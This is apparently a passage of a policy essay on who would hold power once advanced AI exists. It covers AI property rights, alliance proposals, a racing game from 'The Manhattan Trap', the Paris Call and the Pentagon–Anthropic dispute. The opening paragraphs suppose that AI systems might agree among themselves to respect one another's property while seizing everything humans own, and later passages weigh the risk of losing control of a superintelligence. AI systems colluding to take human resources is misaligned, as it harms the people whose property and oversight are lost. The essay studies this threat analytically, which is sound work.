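Other defenders of AI property rights offer a reason for peace that doesn't require humans to be useful. *The case for AI property rights* argues that owners avoid seizing other people's property, even when it would be easy, because they fear being next. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that AI systems would want legal protection from one another. Ben had a similar reason to protect Cleo. But among power-holders with 2, 4, 7 and 10 units, the others expelled the weakest because it couldn't help restrain anyone. AI systems might likewise agree to respect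 one another's property but seize everything humans own.

Barnett suggests that today's AI systems could want a rule protecting less capable agents, including humans, because they may one day be weak compared with newer systems. In Mohseni's model, punishment by other AI systems for breaking this rule would count as a cost of conflict. Unlike the damage humans can do, this punishment might keep pace with AI capability, because the systems imposing it would also be growing stronger. This seems a better basis for lasting legal protection than trade, but it requires AI systems to see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

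### If AI remains a tool

If LeCun is right that AI will only ever pursue the goals people give it, the second party in the model would be the people who control the AI, and α would measure how much they care about everyone else. The arithmetic would be the same. If their machines could do without other people's work, and other people couldn't make them lose much in a conflict, the controllers would give up resources for the rest of humanity only if they cared enough. Most people care about others to some degree, so α would probably not be zero. But even generous controllers might face rivals with their own AI, and the pressure to keep up could leave less for everyone else.

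## Would an alliance that controls advanced AI share power?

A group of governments and companies, rather than a single ruler, may end up controlling advanced AI. While building it, they would need one another's chips, money and researchers, which would give them a reason to share power. Whether they continued to share it afterwards would depend on what each could still withhold from the others.

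### Who supplies what

Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. Companies provide most of the money. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

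The market for models is much more open. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best available model at some price point has risen from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically holds that position for only a few months.

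A large market share doesn't always bring the power to set terms. If a cloud company has 70% of a market but its rivals have plenty of spare computing at a price 5% higher, it can raise its own price by only about 5% before customers leave. A firm whose lenses make up 1% of the cost of a data centre could demand far more if nobody else made them. The Dutch company ASML is in roughly this position because it is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines need a light source built in California, which gives the American government some influence over where ASML can sell them.

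Contracts can also shift power without changing anyone's market share. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest early investor and once had a right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft had given up this right, which made OpenAI freer to use other suppliers. They also announced that OpenAI had committed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

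Cheap models are therefore only partly reassuring, because a country could benefit from falling prices for years and still have no good response if prices rose or it lost access. The OECD warns that countries without much AI of their own could face higher prices, interruptions, export controls or denial of access to the best models. Adam Segal adds that companies could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

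### Four proposals

Proposals for controlling advanced AI differ in whom they would admit and in what would protect members afterwards.

| Proposal | Who is inside | Can a member leave? | Who enforces the terms? | What could prevent later exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead held by allied democracies | The United States and chosen allies | Yes, but it may lose the best models | Mainly the United States | Supplies the leader still needs |
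| A single international project | States that sign a treaty | Yes, but it may not start a rival project | The members together | Voting rules and shared control of the equipment |
| A coalition of middle powers | States other than the United States and China | Easily, if either makes a better offer | The members, by withholding supplies | No member can manage alone |
| Wide distribution of models | Anyone with suitable hardware | Yes, without permission | Nobody | Owners cannot recall copies |

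The case for a democratic lead in AI rests on the belief that somebody will end up dominant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the argument that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. The leader could then develop weapons that disable its rivals' defences at little cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has therefore called for a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference.

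Such a guarantee would come when the other side was least able to enforce it. Allies could have the same problem, as Britain found after the Second World War. In 1943 Britain joined its atomic bomb programme to the American one, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing its nuclear secrets, even with Britain, a democratic ally that had contributed to the work. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

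One proposal is to end the race with a single international project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy and two co-authors proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would jointly develop the most advanced AI, share the benefits among themselves and ban all other such projects. The ban would give researchers more time to work on safety, but a member state that disliked the terms could neither start its own project nor join another.

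Fair voting rules might help an alliance share power. In Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, the American member began with 61% of the votes, but under the agreement that took effect in 1973 no member could cast more than 40%. Other countries had some leverage because an international telephone network is of little use unless they join it. An advanced AI project might not need its members in the same way, so they might have less leverage.

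Middle powers such as Japan, India, South Korea and the European Union hope to become strong in chips, energy, talent or another part of the supply chain. They also hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it. Adam Segal doubts that they could catch up if development keeps requiring enormous amounts of computing, or if AI starts to improve itself. But they could bargain with the leaders without matching them, because Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips and Japanese materials would be hard to replace quickly. The greater danger is that either leader could offer one member early access to its best models in return for breaking with the others, much as Napoleon offered Hanover to Prussia.

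Advocates of wide distribution want developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can run the models themselves. The OECD credits open-source development with making it cheaper to enter the market and reducing dependence on a few providers. Nobody can recall a published copy, so its users are better protected than they would be by a promise of access. However, they still need chips, and the developer may keep its next model private. Criminals can also keep their copies and remove a model's safeguards.

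### Could winning the race defeat its purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and concludes that racing to build it would be self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its defences would have reason to attack the leader's data centres first. The AI would probably have to improve very fast to give such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race would increase this last danger because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

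The paper compares the choice with a game in which each side can hold back or race. Both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The paper's table seems to swap these last two figures, since its argument works only with the order given here.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite imperfect inspections might create enough trust.

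| Value of winning alone | Chance of rival restraint needed to justify holding back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 12 | Racing is always better |

Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how good winning would be. In another example from the paper, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which the United States considers equally bad, so it builds. But there might also be a 15% chance that a project that stayed under control would destroy American democracy. If that is just as bad, the total risk from building is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and the United States should hold back.

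Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that courts, elections and a divided government would make a takeover less likely in the United States than in China. Aschenbrenner puts his hope in the checks and balances the founders designed. These are a real advantage, but they depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, and AI might replace many of them. Supporters can also reply that an AI lead might be useful without being decisive, which would give rivals less reason to attack and make a coup harder. This reply is better, but it weakens the case for hurrying, because coming second would no longer be a disaster.

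Inspections may also work less well than the paper suggests. It says a superintelligence project would probably need huge data centres that other states could see, but a footnote acknowledges that this could change if developers managed to spread training across many sites or make it much more efficient.

Another weakness is that the paper treats each state as a single decision-maker. Winning might be worth 2 to the winning country's citizens, who could lose their democracy, but 12 to the leader who would gain control over them. That leader may enter a race even after seeing proof that it is bad for the nation.

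### Who signed the Paris Call?

On 9 November 2026, six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations became the first signatories of the Paris Call for AI safety and security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A list published the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia.

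The developers make the clearest promise, committing to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", even during training. That promise can't cover published models that other people run. Developers also agree to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Everyone promises to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in a country without such standards.

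The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties and gives nobody the power to inspect signatories. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits it. Neither version explains how anyone would check a suspicious project, though a pact to avoid a race would depend on such checks. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

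Members lose almost nothing by leaving, so nobody can use the call to dominate them. But the call also doesn't give countries like Finland or Sierra Leone a right to anyone else's chips or models. The signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could help smaller states judge the systems they rely on, but a state that learned its supplier's model was unsafe would still have to find another supplier.

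### Who decides how the Pentagon may use Claude?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a harder test, because one side had made binding commitments and the other wanted to change them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for purposes including offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

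In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the company that he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over his department, and gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would label it a danger to national security. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

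Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Hegseth's order resembles the threat by Basu's landlord to boycott any merchant who served the labourer. Anthropic could expect to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but the order also threatened its business with companies that had no dispute with it.

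Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk in its systems.

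On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

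Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a critical military supplier should not keep control over the military's lawful operations. This is a fair concern, since voters can't remove a company's executives. But the Pentagon could have addressed it by changing suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. For a prospective ally, this is the more worrying part of the case, because it makes refusing riskier.

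Anthropic could at least go to court under the American constitution. A foreign government that lost access to an American model after a similar refusal would probably have no such protection. Anthropic's limits had little effect because the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models. That might have protected Americans from surveillance, but it would also have given a few companies a joint veto over an elected government.

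### What could a partner rely on?

A partner is best protected by safeguards that would still work if the leader expelled it from the alliance. These include chips on the partner's own territory and a copy of the model, as long as the leader can't disable them remotely, and control of a supply the leader can't replace. A vote on the alliance's board is weaker protection because the leader could ignore it and carry on alone. The vote would count for more if starting a major training run on the shared computers required digital keys held in several countries.

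A leader may promise its partners future profits, consultation, access to the next model or limits on how that model is used, but all of these promises depend on the leader's continued goodwill. The more the leader can produce without its partners, the smaller the share it has reason to give them, so a promise they could rely on at the start may become unreliable once AI can replace what they contribute.

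Partners therefore have the most bargaining power before the project succeeds, and should use it to obtain things they can keep, such as chips and models. Even these lose value as the chips age and better models appear. A partner that had last year's model but couldn't train a new one could still leave the alliance, but it would fall further behind every year it stayed out.
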